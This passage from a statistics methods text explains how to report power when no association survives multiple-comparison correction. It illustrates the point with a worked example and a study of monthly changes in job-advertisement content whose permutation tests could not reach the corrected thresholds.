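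A result in which nothing survives correction needs a statement of power, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the associations are absent or the study was too small. In the running example, if two responses to one prompt correlate at 0.3, the held-out standard error is about 0.12 standard deviations. If only one of the 200 candidates has a real association, it has to be at least 3.66 standard errors from zero to pass. The researchers could write:

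> None of the 200 candidate associations remained significant after correction. The held-out test had an 80% chance of detecting a single association of 0.55 standard deviations, but only a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.37. We therefore can't rule out moderate associations.

Detecting the smaller association 80% of the time with the same number of candidates would take about 225 held-out prompts instead of 100.

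The effect size in a power calculation should come from outside the results, such as the smallest association that would matter to the researchers. Using the selection estimates will make the calculated power too high. Using the held-out estimate adds no information, because the test result already determines the power it gives. For example, a result exactly at the threshold always gives a power of about 50%.

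The number of candidates that pass before correction still matters. Six passes in the selected direction out of 200 candidates is about what chance would produce. If 25 pass and none survives correction, the list probably contains real associations, but the study was too small to show which ones are real. Researchers can report this without naming any.

Cao and colleagues tested whether job advertisements for an occupation changed from one month to another, and no difference remained significant after correction. They still reported the counts, such as data preparation appearing in 9 of 13 data-scientist advertisements in December and 4 of 13 in January, but did not treat them as established changes. They also warned that the monthly samples were small.

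A power calculation would have shown that some of these comparisons had almost no chance of reaching significance. The test swaps the labels within linked groups of advertisements and compares the results with the original difference. With 13 pairs there are at most 8,192 ways to do this, so the p-value can't be below about 0.0001. A single real difference among the 1,867 tests in that set would have needed a p-value below 0.00003, so it would have failed even if every December advertisement had mentioned data preparation and no January advertisement had. One comparison for business analysts had only five advertisements per month, so its p-value couldn't be below 0.03. That is about a hundred times the threshold for a single finding among the 176 tests in that set.
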